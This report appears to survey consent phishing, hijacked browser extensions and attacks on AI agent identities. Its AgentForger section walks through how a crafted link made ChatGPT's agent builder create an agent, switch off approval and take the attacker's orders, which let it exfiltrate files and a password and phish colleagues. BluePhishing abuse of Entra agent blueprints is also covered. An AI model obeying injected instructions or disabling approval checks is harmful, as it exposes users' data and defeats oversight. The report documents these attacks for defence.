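Under an approval workflow, an administrator who gets dozens of requests a week may start to approve them by reflex, as users do, and an administrator's mistake can expose the whole tenant. An administrator can also approve an agent blueprint, the template from which Entra creates agent identities. Requiring administrator approval is still the safer default for mail and files, provided that only a few people can approve and they have time to check. If an organisation shortens the queue by letting many people approve requests, it gives attackers more targets.

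Okta argues that neither users nor administrators can do this job well with the tools they have. Users see genuine sign-in and consent pages with little information about the app behind them, so training them to spot malicious apps should not be the main defence. Administrators have to manage connections separately in each service, and Okta says the average large organisation has more than 200 core applications. Okta also says its own security team has blocked thousands of apps that requested access to just one of its main platforms. It expects AI agents to make the problem much worse.

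Okta's proposed Cross App Access would move these decisions to the identity provider, the service staff use to sign in to work applications. Administrators would set rules there for which apps and agents may get data from which other services, and with what scopes. The identity provider could then block or record any other request. Users could choose only from approved connections and in many cases would see no consent screen.

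Okta sells an identity provider, so the plan would make Okta's own product more important, although the OpenID Foundation's white paper on agents also favours central policy. A harder problem is that someone still has to judge each connection before approving it. Cross App Access would centralise that work, but an attacker who deceived the person in charge of the approved list could get a malicious agent approved for many users, who might never see a consent screen. It also works only with applications whose makers adopt it, and it would not help the people in the FBI's warning, whose personal accounts are not managed through an employer's identity provider.

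## Browser extensions that turned malicious after installation

A browser extension that an administrator has checked carefully may be different a week later. When its developer uploads a new version to the Chrome Web Store or Microsoft's Edge Add-ons store, the browser soon installs it, normally without telling the user. Automatic updates are useful because they deliver security fixes, but they also let whoever publishes the next version decide what runs in every browser that has the extension.

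The person who controls a browser extension may no longer be the person its users trusted when they installed it. Developers sell their extensions, and attackers steal developers' access to the store. Some publishers also run honest extensions for years before exploiting the people who installed them.

### The Great Suspender, sold to a new owner

The Great Suspender was a Chrome extension with around two million users that suspended inactive tabs. Its maintainer sold it to an unknown buyer in June 2020, according to an XDA Developers report excerpted on Slashdot, and by November people who followed the project closely were warning that it might be running malicious code.

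Version 7.1.8 of The Great Suspender ran code from a remote server, according to HotHardware's *Google Yanks Great Suspender Extension From Chrome Web Store Over Malware Threat*. The new owner could therefore change what the extension did without publishing another version. Microsoft blocked the extension on Edge, and the owner then released version 7.1.9 without the suspect code. But the same owner could put the code back in any later update, as CNCF TAG Security's *The Great Suspender* (2021) pointed out. The owner also refused to publish the source code, which had been open before the sale.

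On February 4, 2021, Google removed the extension from its store and from people's browsers. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) describes millions of tabs vanishing at once, many of them hard to recover. Eight months after the sale, this was probably the first sign for most users that anything had changed.

Extensions are still being bought and sold. The Hacker News (2026) reports that QuickLens, a tool for searching the screen with Google Lens, was up for sale two days after its release in October 2025. It changed owners on February 1, 2026, and a malicious update followed on February 17. According to SC Media, the update went to about 7,000 users and tried to steal cryptocurrency, and Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge.

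### Cyberhaven, whose publishing access an attacker stole

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from moving company data where it shouldn't go. Its Chrome extension can, for instance, block someone from copying a file from an important database into an insecure online tool (SiliconANGLE, *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users*, 2024). Employers buy the product, so many people who had the extension probably never chose it themselves.

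On December 24, 2024, Cyberhaven received an email at its extension's public support address saying that the extension had violated Chrome Web Store policies and might be removed. Other developers received similar emails, some complaining of "unnecessary details in the description", according to Tech Monitor. heise online's *Login data and chatGPT keys targeted* reports that the subject lines named the recipient's own extension. A developer who depends on the store for distribution has good reason to deal with such a message quickly.

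The link led a Cyberhaven employee to a genuine Google consent screen for an app named "Privacy Policy Extension", and the employee accepted. The app asked for permission to publish extensions in the Chrome Web Store, according to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign*. That scope is unusual for consent phishing, and it let the attacker replace Cyberhaven's extension without reading any email.

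The employee's account had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, which adds stricter safeguards for people at high risk of attack. Cyberhaven (2024) found that the attacker never obtained the employee's Google credentials and that no multi-factor prompt appeared. The employee was probably already signed in. Advanced Protection limits which outside apps can reach Gmail and Drive, but it evidently did not stop an app that requested permission to publish extensions.

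Ting (2024), the company's chief executive, writes in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* that the attacker used the employee's credentials for the store. According to the more precise technical analysis, the attacker got into the store through the permissions the employee had granted to the app.

The attacker copied a clean version of the extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4. Google's reviewers approved it.

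| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| December 24 | The employee approves the attacker's app |
| December 25, 1:32 am | The malicious code becomes active |
| December 25, 11:54 pm | Cyberhaven's security team detects it |
| Within the next hour | Cyberhaven removes the malicious version from the store |
| December 26, 2:50 am | The malicious code stops being active |
| December 26, 10:09 am | Cyberhaven notifies affected customers |

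The malicious code was active for just over 25 hours, and Cyberhaven was unaware of it for the first 22. It remained active for about two hours after the malicious version was removed from the store. As Or Eshed of the browser security company LayerX explained to The Hacker News (2024), attackers can keep collecting data as long as the malicious version stays on a computer. Cyberhaven replaced it with a clean version, 24.10.5, which reached users through the same automatic update system that had delivered the malicious one.

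Nobody has published a count of the browsers that ran the malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension. LayerX (2024) wrote that the extension's 400,000-plus users were "presumably impacted", but only Chrome-based browsers that updated during the 25 hours the version was available received the code. Most of that time was Christmas Day, when many work computers would have been off. Cyberhaven says only that the version reached a portion of its customers, so 400,000 is an upper limit.

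Once installed, the malicious version contacted the attacker's server for a list of websites to target. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the target was always Facebook. If the user was signed in there, the extension copied the session cookies, an access token, and details of any business and advertising accounts. It also watched for clicks on pages that displayed QR codes, which Cyberhaven believes was meant to help the attacker get past second-factor checks. These users had approved nothing and seen no consent screen, but were exposed because one employee at their supplier had accepted one.

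Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that an investigation by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton identified more than 30 other extensions that the campaign against Cyberhaven may also have compromised, with over 2.6 million users between them. The Record's *Hackers target dozens of VPN and AI extensions for Google Chrome* gives a similar user total for 36 extensions. Both totals count users of suspect extensions, not confirmed victims. Some of the 36 extensions may not belong in the count, since The Hacker News reports that their own developers had probably added the data-gathering code to make money.

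After the attack, Cyberhaven stopped letting staff approve OAuth apps themselves and gave that decision to its security team. This would probably have stopped the attack if the reviewer had questioned why an app about a privacy policy needed permission to publish software. The company also removed several senior developers' permanent access to the Chrome Web Store and set up alerts to security staff for each new version. Cyberhaven complained that the store offered few such controls and did not let it sign the extension itself. It therefore planned to host the extension on its own servers and have its desktop software check each copy for tampering.

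### ShadyPanda, a publisher that changed its own extensions

Koi, a company that sells monitoring of extensions and similar software, traced seven years of extensions from a publisher, or group of linked publishers, that it named ShadyPanda. Koi's *4.3 Million Browsers Infected*, published on December 1, 2025, describes five extensions that behaved properly for years until an update in mid-2024 made them malicious. The best known was Clean Master, with more than 200,000 installs. Some ShadyPanda extensions carried Google's "Featured" and "Verified" marks.

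After the update, each extension contacted a server every hour, then downloaded and ran whatever JavaScript the server provided. At the time of Koi's analysis, that code recorded every page the user visited, but the server could have supplied code to steal passwords an hour later. If someone opened the browser's developer tools to inspect an extension, it switched to harmless behaviour.

Only about 300,000 of the 4.3 million users had the five extensions that Koi shows turning malicious. The other four million had five more extensions from a related publisher, which appeared on Edge around 2023. Koi says these collected browsing data and describes two of them as comprehensive spyware, but does not show that they were ever harmless. They were still in Microsoft's store when Koi published its findings. Microsoft then removed them, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser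 Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025).

It is also unclear how long the publisher had planned the change. Koi says ShadyPanda learned the slow approach from cruder schemes in 2023 and early 2024, when stores kept catching its extensions. But three of the five long-lived extensions had been in the store since 2018 or 2019. The publisher may have planned the change from the start, or may have noticed much later that the extensions were valuable. The difference doesn't matter to users, because either way the extension did what it claimed when they installed it.

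### Store review and the ban on remote code

Google reviewed the malicious Cyberhaven update before publishing it, so Koi slightly overstates the problem when it argues that stores review an extension when it is first submitted and then stop paying attention. Maddock, in *Losing 50000 Chrome extension users*, also describes waiting 12 hours for Google to approve a correction to an extension already in the store. But reviewers caught none of the three cases in time, and with The Great Suspender and ShadyPanda, much of the harmful code was not in the package they reviewed.

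Manifest V3, Chrome's current rules for extensions, addresses that gap by requiring an extension to include all the code it runs in the package that the store reviews. The extension may still download data, such as settings. This rule would have applied to The Great Suspender's version 7.1.8, but in 2020 Chrome still accepted extensions built under the older rules.

The rule would not have stopped the Cyberhaven attack, because the malicious code was already inside the package. The code contacted the attacker's server to fetch a configuration file naming the sites to target.

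ShadyPanda's extensions broke the rule against remote code by including an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out, to run the JavaScript they downloaded. The browser blocks ordinary attempts to run remote code, but it treated this JavaScript as data being read by the extension's own packaged program. Google's policy also forbids this technique, so a reviewer who recognised the interpreter could have rejected the update. Skills, the packages of instructions that add abilities to AI agents, blur the line between code and data further, because their plain text can change after installation and redirect the agent.

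### What a permission prompt misses

Chrome asks the user again only if an update needs access that would bring up a new warning, and it disables the extension until the user accepts. In Firefox, the old version stays installed and usable if the user refuses, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*.

Honest developers can lose users because of the prompt. Palant (2016) points out in *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* that many users never turn a disabled extension back on. It is therefore safer for a developer to ask for broad access at the start than to add permissions later. When an update to Maddock's extension for watching videos together needed a permission for handling pop-up windows, users left after seeing the request, so he withdrew it and made the permission optional. A developer who wants to avoid such losses will ask for every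 permission in the first version, and anyone who later buys or hijacks the extension will inherit them all.

An attacker with that much access has no reason to ask for more. Cyberhaven's extension already had to watch what people did on websites, so its existing permissions covered code that read Facebook pages. ShadyPanda's update was also silent. Chrome's permission prompt would not have alerted users to either update, and it could have helped with The Great Suspender only if version 7.1.8 needed more access than earlier versions. QuickLens users had a better chance of being alerted, since SC Media reports that its malicious update requested new permissions. However, Chrome asks only about new permissions that carry a warning.

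A case from July 2026 shows how small a harmful change can be. ModHeader, which developers use to edit the headers browsers send to websites, had about 900,000 users on Chrome. In *Hidden Exfiltration Capability Discovered in a Trusted, 900,000-User Chrome Web store Extension*, Kelly, Moor and colleagues (2026) report that it contained a complete system for recording the domains people visited, encrypting them and uploading them about once a day. The upload was switched off because the code collected data only if the user's browser was on a list, and that list was empty.

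An update could have filled in that list with a few characters, and users would have seen no prompt because it needed no new permission. Kelly and colleagues at the British security company Stripe OLT also checked the file against Google's digital signature and confirmed that the code came from the official store. Some automated scanners had rated the extension as high as 95 out of 100 for safety.

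The ModHeader extension reported installations, updates and removals to an advertising service, despite a public promise not to collect user data. Google and Microsoft removed it from their stores, where it had 1.6 million installs in total (Fadilpašić, *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader*, 2026). ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026) reports no evidence that the extension had sent anyone's browsing history, and Kelly and colleagues make no claim about what its original author intended.

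Narrower access would reduce the harm from such updates without depending on a prompt. Chrome users can restrict an extension to chosen sites or let it read a page only when they click on it. Keeping Cyberhaven's extension off Facebook would have protected a user's Facebook account, but a product that watches for leaking data is meant to run on nearly every site. Broad access was similarly easy to justify for The Great Suspender, which managed every tab. Restricting access would have been most practical for Clean Master, which users could plausibly have kept off most pages. That restriction still might not have hidden their browsing history, since an extension can get the addresses of open tabs through a separate permission.

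### Allowlists and remote disabling

Organisations can go further and block every extension that is not on an approved list, as the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) recommended after the Cyberhaven attack. An allowlist would have kept The Great Suspender and Clean Master off work computers whose administrators saw no need for them. It would not have protected Cyberhaven's customers, who had bought the product and so would have approved its extension. An allowlist usually identifies an extension by an ID that doesn't change, so the extension stays approved even if it is sold or hijacked, or if its developer turns malicious.

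Requiring approval for each version would close that gap, but somebody would have to examine every update, and security fixes would arrive later. Cyberhaven planned a compromise in which it would release updates gradually and let each customer decide when to take them. If version 24.10.4 had gone to only a small group of computers on the first day, the attack would have reached far fewer people.

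As a last resort, the browser maker can disable an extension remotely, as Google did with The Great Suspender. This works on copies already installed, whereas removing an extension from the store only prevents new installations. Kelly and colleagues warned organisations to look for ModHeader on their own machines after Google had delisted it, and Koi gave a similar warning about ShadyPanda's extensions. Remote disabling could have stopped the code in all three cases, but only after someone had recognised the extension as malicious, which took about a day for Cyberhaven and more than a year for ShadyPanda.

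An extension can also stay in one company's store after another company has removed it. The day after Google acted against The Great Suspender, Microsoft's store still offered it. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) compared the two stores and found 11 extensions, with almost 134,000 users, that had stayed available on Edge for an average of 551 days after Google removed them for containing malware.

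Even after Cyberhaven replaced its extension, the stolen Facebook cookies and tokens could have kept working until they expired or someone revoked them. Removing an AI agent can likewise leave its access in place.

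## AgentForger, a link that built a ChatGPT agent

An attacker who hijacks a browser extension gains access that its users approved long before. In June 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security software for AI agents, found a way to gain such access without hijacking any software. They wrote a link to the real ChatGPT website that made ChatGPT build a new agent, connect it to the victim's mail, files and chat, and set it to work for an attacker. They named the flaw AgentForger.

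### How a person builds a workspace agent

OpenAI launched workspace agents in April 2026 for repetitive office work, such as gathering figures every Friday and sharing a report. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that users decide which tools and data an agent can use, what it can do and when it needs approval. The user describes a job in ordinary language to a chatbot, called the builder, which sets up an agent to do it. OpenAI's help page and Zenity Labs describe much the same setup steps, with a decision for the user at each one.

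1. The user picks a template or starts from a blank page. A template comes with a basic structure and suggested tools.
2. The user writes what the agent should do. The builder turns this into a draft plan, which the user can change before telling it to go ahead.
3. The user chooses the agent's connectors. A service that the user has never linked to ChatGPT has to be connected first, usually through a consent screen. One that is already linked can simply be added.
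4. The user decides which actions need approval. Actions that change something, such as sending or deleting an email, start out at "Always ask".
5. The user tries the agent in a preview with a sample request, and corrects it if the result is wrong.
6. The user publishes the agent, chooses who else can use it, and can put it on a schedule.

A careless person could make a bad choice at any of these steps, but nobody should be able to go through all six by accident.

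### What the link did

Many AI services accept links that contain a prompt, so that users can share requests with colleagues. In the safer version, the page puts the text in the prompt box and waits for the user to send it. ChatGPT's agent builder also accepted such links, but Zenity Labs found that it submitted the text as soon as the page loaded. Whoever wrote the link therefore gave the builder its first instructions, which it carried out in the victim's signed-in account.

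Attackers could already use links of this kind against other AI products. In CometJacking (October 2025), LayerX showed that a link could make Perplexity's Comet browser collect data from connected services and send it to an attacker. In Reprompt (January 2026), Varonis researchers used a link to extract data from the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot.

The researchers hid their link behind a button in an email about a time-saving agent template, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. The pretext was well chosen because someone who clicks such a button expects an agent builder to open. As in CoPhish, checking the web address would not have helped, since it was genuine.

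After the click, the builder went through the steps that the user was supposed to control. It created an agent from the "Chief of Staff" template and connected it to the victim's mail, calendars, Slack and Teams. It then turned off approval, published the agent, gave it a schedule and started it. A week before Zenity Labs reported the flaw, OpenAI had made the builder ask users more questions during setup, but the link included an instruction not to ask any.

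The victim saw no new consent screen because the instructions limited the builder to services that the victim had already connected. Microsoft and Google had no new app to ask the victim to approve. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that Microsoft permissions go to OpenAI's verified ChatGPT application. The new agent used that application's existing access, so the verified badge was accurate and Microsoft's stricter consent defaults had nothing to block. An administrator checking Entra would not have found a suspicious new grant.

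In AgentForger, the attacker used an approval that the victim had knowingly given to a legitimate service, perhaps months earlier, so the attack wasn't consent phishing in the strict sense.

The attack depended on turning off approval. With the default setting, the agent could have read the victim's mail and files but would have needed the victim's permission to email anything to the attacker. The link included instructions for the builder to switch every connected service to "Never ask", and The Decoder reports that the finished agent had that setting for all of them.

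SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* calls the agent invisible and says some of the instructions hid it, but Zenity Labs describes no such instructions. The builder opened in the victim's browser, so an attentive person could have watched it build the agent. The finished agent should also have appeared in the victim's agent list under "Built by me", although someone who had closed the page and forgotten about it would have had little reason to look there.

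### Forging an agent instead of a request

Zenity Labs classifies AgentForger as cross-site request forgery, a decades-old attack on websites. When a user is signed in to a site, their browser sends the site's session cookie with each request, sometimes even when the request comes from a link in an email or on another website. Suppose a webmail service changes a user's forwarding address whenever their browser opens a particular URL. An attacker can send that URL to a signed-in user, and if the user clicks it, their mail goes to the attacker. The request is valid and comes from the user's own browser, so the service can't distinguish it from one the user meant to make.

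Opening a link should never be enough to change anything important. That old rule fits AgentForger better than another common defense, in which a website puts a secret value in its own pages and rejects any request that lacks it. The secret value might not have stopped AgentForger, because the builder's own page submitted the instructions and would have had the value.

A forged request usually does one thing, which the attacker has to choose beforehand, and the attacker often can't see the website's reply. An agent is far more useful to an attacker because it can take new instructions the next day, work out which services it needs, and send back what it finds. It can also find out what the company's files are called and who handles its payments, so the attacker doesn't have to know.

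AgentForger involved both a misled agent and a planted one. The misled agent was the builder, which followed instructions that its user had not written. It built the planted agent, whose own instructions came from the attacker. OpenAI's built-in safeguards against misleading outside content would have had trouble with the attacker's emails, because the planted agent's own instructions told it to obey them.

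### A preview on real accounts, and a run every five minutes

The preview used the victim's real accounts, so an agent could send real emails during it, subject to whatever approval settings it had at the time. There is a case for testing an agent on real data, since an invented mailbox may not reveal how it will handle the user's own. With approval left on, the user would also have had a chance to stop the agent before it sent anything.

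In the attack, the builder had already published the agent and turned approval off when it started the preview. The preview was therefore the agent's first working run rather than a check before publication, and no approval prompt appeared.

The agent also had to keep running after the victim closed the page. The builder gave it twelve hourly schedules, staggered five minutes apart, so the agent started every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Anyone cleaning up would have had to deal with all twelve schedules.

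On each run, the agent searched the victim's Outlook inbox for emails from the attacker with a preset word at the start of the subject line. It carried out the instructions in them and emailed back the results. This did not require the attacker to sign in to the victim's account or the victim to open ChatGPT again. Since the agent ran in OpenAI's cloud, software that monitors employees' computers would have had little to detect.

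However, the emails with the attacker's orders arrived in the victim's own inbox, and Zenity Labs does not describe any attempt to hide them. The number of runs might also have revealed the agent, but it would not have raised the bill, because workspace agents were free until July 6 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, 2026). They now use paid credits, so an agent that runs 288 times a day should be easier to notice.

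### What the test agent did

In a second post, Zenity Labs describes the orders it sent to the finished agent. The first was to map the organisation. The agent searched mail, chat, files and calendars, and reported on people and their roles, Slack channels, regular meetings and current projects, including an acquisition and preparations for a board meeting. An intruder would normally need time to gather this information and would risk being noticed while doing so.

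The researchers then asked the agent to look for anything important in the victim's email and shared files, without saying what that might be. It found the draft terms of a merger or acquisition, a board presentation that mentioned missed revenue and planned job cuts, and a list of all employees with their contact details and pay. In other tests it collected invoices and suppliers' payment details. Each of these services holds sensitive material, and an agent that can search them together can also use an email to work out which file matters.

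In another order, the researchers told the agent to search Slack for passwords, presenting the task as a graded exercise in preventing data leaks. The agent found a database username and password and emailed both to the attacker. The researchers don't report whether it would have refused a plain request for passwords, so it is unclear how much the pretext mattered. An attacker with a working database password could keep using it after the company deleted the agent.

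The agent also sent messages in the victim's name. A group message on Teams asked colleagues to confirm their login for a new sign-in system and linked to a fake Microsoft page that collected passwords. The researchers also tested a phishing message on Slack, a request to approve a wire transfer of $242,500, and a calendar invitation that included the attacker. Colleagues have more reason to trust such messages than an email from outside, as the Google Docs worm showed in 2017.

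The attack might have spread as that worm did. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) says that the test agent's phishing messages led to more compromised agents. The two technical posts describe only messages that led to fake login pages or attempted fraud, so there is less evidence for this spread than for the rest of the attack. It is still plausible, because an agent that can send colleagues a link to a fake login page could also send them the link that builds an agent.

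These were staged tests, and the people who wrote the orders knew what they hoped to demonstrate. The tests show that the agent could do this work with the access it had. A real company might have had more or fewer passwords in Slack.

### Who was exposed

The attack worked only if the victim was signed in to ChatGPT, had access to workspace agents, had already connected at least one service, and clicked the link. Zenity says every organisation using workspace agents with connected services was exposed. Within an organisation, the risk depended on who could build agents. OpenAI leaves workspace agents off by default for Enterprise customers, and administrators who turn them on can let some staff run agents without letting them build any.

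The exposure was also fairly short. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, through Bugcrowd, a service that passes researchers' findings to companies. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on June 8. Zenity made it public on July 23. The researchers don't say when the flaw first appeared, but workspace agents had existed for only 47 days when OpenAI fixed it.

Zenity says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* also reports no abuse. Neither source explains how anyone checked. OpenAI was in the best position to check, because an agent with twelve staggered schedules and no approval prompts would stand out in its records.

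Customers could also have looked for such an agent. OpenAI's security overview, published before Zenity's report, says that Enterprise and Edu customers can obtain every agent's full configuration, a record of each change to it and a trace of each run. Nearly all events reach the exported logs within half an hour. A security team that collected these logs could have read the attacker's instructions in full, though the agent might have run six times before the first entry arrived. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, says that existing security controls "were never built to see" such an agent. That may be true of older tools, and many organisations had probably not set up log collection for a product that was a few weeks old.

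### The two causes and the one known fix

Zenity Labs traces AgentForger to two design choices. The builder ran instructions from a link without asking the user, and it let instructions in ordinary language change security settings, including whether the agent needed approval. In its public statement, Zenity mentions only the first and calls it the root cause.

OpenAI eliminated the first cause by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions, so such a link can no longer start the builder on an attacker's task. This is a more thorough fix than putting the text in the prompt box and waiting for the user to send it, because a victim who expected a useful template might well have pressed "send". The change would not by itself have stopped any agent that an attacker had already created.

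Much less is known about the second cause. OpenAI's release notes up to late October list no change to how the builder handles approval settings. On June 8, the day of the fix, they announced new controls over when ChatGPT asks before using an app, but those controls cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's guide for administrators, workspace agents still follow the approval settings chosen by whoever built them. In November, the help page still said that people building agents could switch some apps to "Never ask", but not whether they could do this by telling the builder to or had to change the setting by hand.

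Letting people change approval settings in conversation saves them from searching through menus, which is the builder's purpose. It also helps with scheduled tasks, since an agent that posts a report at six every morning is not much use if it has to wait for someone to press "allow". But an approval setting is there to stop an AI model from doing something its user doesn't want. If another model can turn it off in response to a sentence, the protection depends on that model identifying who wrote the sentence. AgentForger's builder either did not identify the writer or did not take the writer's identity into account.

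An attacker's text can reach a builder through a file or a pasted prompt as well as through a link. OpenAI invites users to drop in a file that describes a job and have ChatGPT turn it into an agent, and people often copy prompts from websites. The ConsentFix attackers relied on victims pasting text when a web page told them to, although that text was a URL from the victim's own browser. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an attack on the agent builder by these routes, but removing one kind of link does not block them.

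OpenAI already uses a safer design for a related feature. A user can ask the builder to restrict what an agent does with an app, for example by letting it send email only to addresses at the user's own company. The builder then writes a rule, which the user reviews before it takes effect. The same design would suit approval settings. The builder could propose "Never ask", but the setting would take effect only if the user clicked to approve it outside the conversation. A hurried user might still click, but an attacker could no longer complete this step without the user.

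Administrators can also set limits that the builder should not be able to override. They can turn off particular actions for the whole workspace or restrict the details that an action accepts, and OpenAI says that agents' own settings remain subject to workspace policies. If an administrator had blocked email to outside addresses, the agent could still have read the attacker's orders and searched the victim's files, but it could not have emailed its findings to the attacker.

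## BluePhishing, one approval that lets an outsider create agents

BluePhishing, an attack that Proofpoint published in November 2026, starts with a genuine Microsoft consent screen. A user who accepts it lets an outsider create up to 250 agent identities in the organisation's Microsoft Entra tenant. AgentForger, by contrast, needed no new consent screen, because the agent used connections the victim had already made. There is no evidence so far that criminals have used BluePhishing.

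### The four objects behind an agent in Entra

Entra Agent ID is the part of Entra that gives AI agents their own identities, so an organisation can control each agent and log what it does. Agents made in Copilot Studio use it. According to Agder in the cloud's *Hooray! Your users are about to become agent architects!* (2026), every Entra customer has it, even those that have not bought Microsoft's separate product for managing agents.

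Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a series of three posts, uses an example to show how the parts work together. A company has built agents called People Team Agents for its personnel department and wants to use them in a subsidiary that has its own tenant.

The company creates an agent blueprint in its main tenant. The blueprint is a template that sets what the agents have in common, such as their description and publisher. When an administrator at the subsidiary approves the blueprint, Entra creates a blueprint principal to represent it in the subsidiary's tenant. Each agent works under its own account, called an agent identity. The subsidiary's agent is called Temporary Access Agent, and it helps staff who are locked out of their accounts. An agent that needs a mailbox or a place in a Teams channel can also have an agent user account, which works much like an employee's.

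| Object | Where it is | Credentials | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blueprint | The publisher's tenant | All of them | Declares which ones agents can inherit |
| Blueprint principal | Each tenant that has approved the blueprint | None | Its own, including those it passes on to agents |
| Agent identity | The same tenant as the principal | None | Its own and any it inherits |
| Agent user account | The same tenant as the principal | None | Its own |

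To act as the Temporary Access Agent, software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra, receives a token for the blueprint principal, and exchanges that for a token for the agent. Nobody can add a credential to the agent itself. Datadog explains that this stops an intruder at the subsidiary from taking over the agent by giving it a second password. But it also means that the agent is controlled by whoever holds the blueprint's credential, which the subsidiary does not have.

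An agent can have two kinds of permission. Application permissions let it act on its own behalf, and an administrator has to grant them. Delegated permissions let it act for a user and correspond to the scopes on an ordinary consent screen. A publisher can make delegated permissions inheritable, so that every agent made from a blueprint gets those granted to the blueprint principal. Entra adds inherited permissions when it issues a token, and Datadog found that they are not visible on the agents.

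### How the attack works

In BluePhishing, the attacker is the publisher of the blueprint that the victim approves. *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes how Proofpoint's researchers carried out the attack. The attacker makes a blueprint in their own tenant and sends the victim a link to Microsoft's consent screen for it. When the victim accepts, Entra creates a blueprint principal in the victim's tenant.

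Entra then gives that principal the AgentIdentity.CreateAsManager permission without requiring anyone's approval. This lets the principal create agent identities and change or delete the ones it has created. Since the attacker holds the blueprint's credential, they can now use their own servers to create agents in the victim's tenant and obtain access tokens for those agents.

The attacker must also name a sponsor, the employee responsible for the new agent. Proofpoint says outsiders can find the necessary identifiers without breaking in. An administrator who looks up the agent may therefore find that its listed sponsor is a colleague who has never heard of it.

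The attacker chooses the inheritable permissions before sending the link. In Proofpoint's test, the agents could read information about the organisation's users and groups. That is much less than access to a mailbox, but it would help an attacker choose whom to deceive next.

Proofpoint found that administrators cannot separately revoke the right to create agents. If they withdraw only the permissions that the victim approved, the principal can still create new agents, although those agents would no longer inherit anything. The inherited user permissions also did not appear in Entra or Microsoft Graph, so an administrator checking one of the attacker's agents could easily conclude that it had no access.

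Proofpoint told Microsoft about BluePhishing before publishing, and Antipov reports no reply or fix. The technique makes malicious use of a feature that works as Microsoft intended. Microsoft documents much of the behaviour, including the automatic right to create agents, which nobody can revoke, and the limit of 250. An administrator can stop a principal from creating agents only by disabling the principal or removing it from the tenant.

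The feature has a legitimate purpose. A company that buys an agent service expects the service to set up the agents it needs without separate approval for each one. But few services would need 250, and Microsoft could let administrators lower the limit or turn off the right for a particular blueprint.

BluePhishing is a demonstration by researchers, as eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) reports, and Antipov says the method has been tested only in an experiment. But some coverage, including TechRadar's headline for Fadilpašić's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (2026), implies that criminals already use it.

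### What an employee can approve and what an administrator can

An ordinary employee who accepts the consent screen can delegate only their own access, while an administrator can approve access for everyone and also grant application permissions.

Creating agent user accounts requires a separate permission. According to the permissions table in Microsoft's documentation, an administrator has to grant it to the blueprint principal and can revoke it. (A less precise sentence on the same page suggests that the principal gets it automatically.) An attacker who has deceived only an employee therefore can't give the new agents mailboxes or put them in Teams channels.

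However, an employee's approval is enough to add the blueprint principal to the tenant, along with the right to create agent identities. A trainee who could not create an account for a new colleague can thus let an outsider create 250 agent accounts. This seems hard to justify, since the consequences go well beyond the trainee's own data.

The extra agents would make cleanup harder, because deleting one leaves the others in place and the principal can make a replacement. They would not give the attacker access to more data, because they all inherit the same permissions. If the trainee approved access to their own calendar, 250 agents could read only that calendar.

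Microsoft's consent policies for apps also apply to blueprints. The defaults that now stop employees from giving apps access to most mail and files should therefore limit what they can grant an outside blueprint. An employee might still be able to approve a blueprint that requests only a basic profile, and its principal would then have the right to create agents.

### How this differs from approving an ordinary app

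An ordinary OAuth app has one identity in each tenant that approves it, so an administrator who finds a malicious app can check that identity's permissions and remove it. A blueprint can have hundreds of identities in one tenant, each with its own name and possibly its own permissions, and the publisher can add more long after the approval.

This also gives an attacker more chances to gain further access. Suppose an agent appears to belong to the personnel department, and an administrator is asked to let it read staff records. The administrator might well approve, since the agent is already in the tenant and lists a colleague as its sponsor. Nobody has demonstrated this second deception, but it would resemble the way attackers used hijacked accounts to make their OAuth apps look internal.

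The agents are weaker than ordinary apps in another respect, because Microsoft blocks them from holding some high-risk permissions that apps can have. An attacker who has already persuaded an administrator to approve something might therefore do more damage with an ordinary app. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) says that Entra's model for agents closely follows the one for apps and inherits many of the same opportunities for abuse.

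An agent identity is also only an account. The token exchange doesn't require a language model, so the attacker could use the account for a persistent agent or for a simple script that copies data every night. If the attacker used it for an agent, BluePhishing would produce a planted agent that runs on the attacker's own servers.

### One stolen credential and several tenants

A legitimate blueprint can also be dangerous if an attacker takes control of it. Datadog demonstrated this with the People Team Agents example in June 2026, five months before Proofpoint's post.

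The researchers assumed that an attacker had hijacked an account in the company's main tenant with the Agent ID Administrator role, which can manage all agents and blueprints there. The attacker added a credential to the People Team Agents blueprint. The blueprint had no agents in the main tenant, so the credential was useless there. But it also worked in the subsidiary's tenant, where it let the attacker act as the Temporary Access Agent.

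That agent could issue temporary access passes, codes that let people sign in without their usual password and second factor. The attacker issued one for an account with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra, and used it to sign in. The attacker then controlled the subsidiary's whole tenant without having deceived or hacked anyone who worked there.

The only special link between the two tenants was the subsidiary's approval of the blueprint. A software supplier with a hundred customers would be in the same position as the main company, and anyone with a single credential for its blueprint could reach the agents in all hundred tenants. Datadog compares this to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which attackers took over an app in one tenant and used it to gain high privileges in another. Ordinary apps therefore carry the same kind of risk, but one blueprint can have many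 more identities and permissions attached to it.

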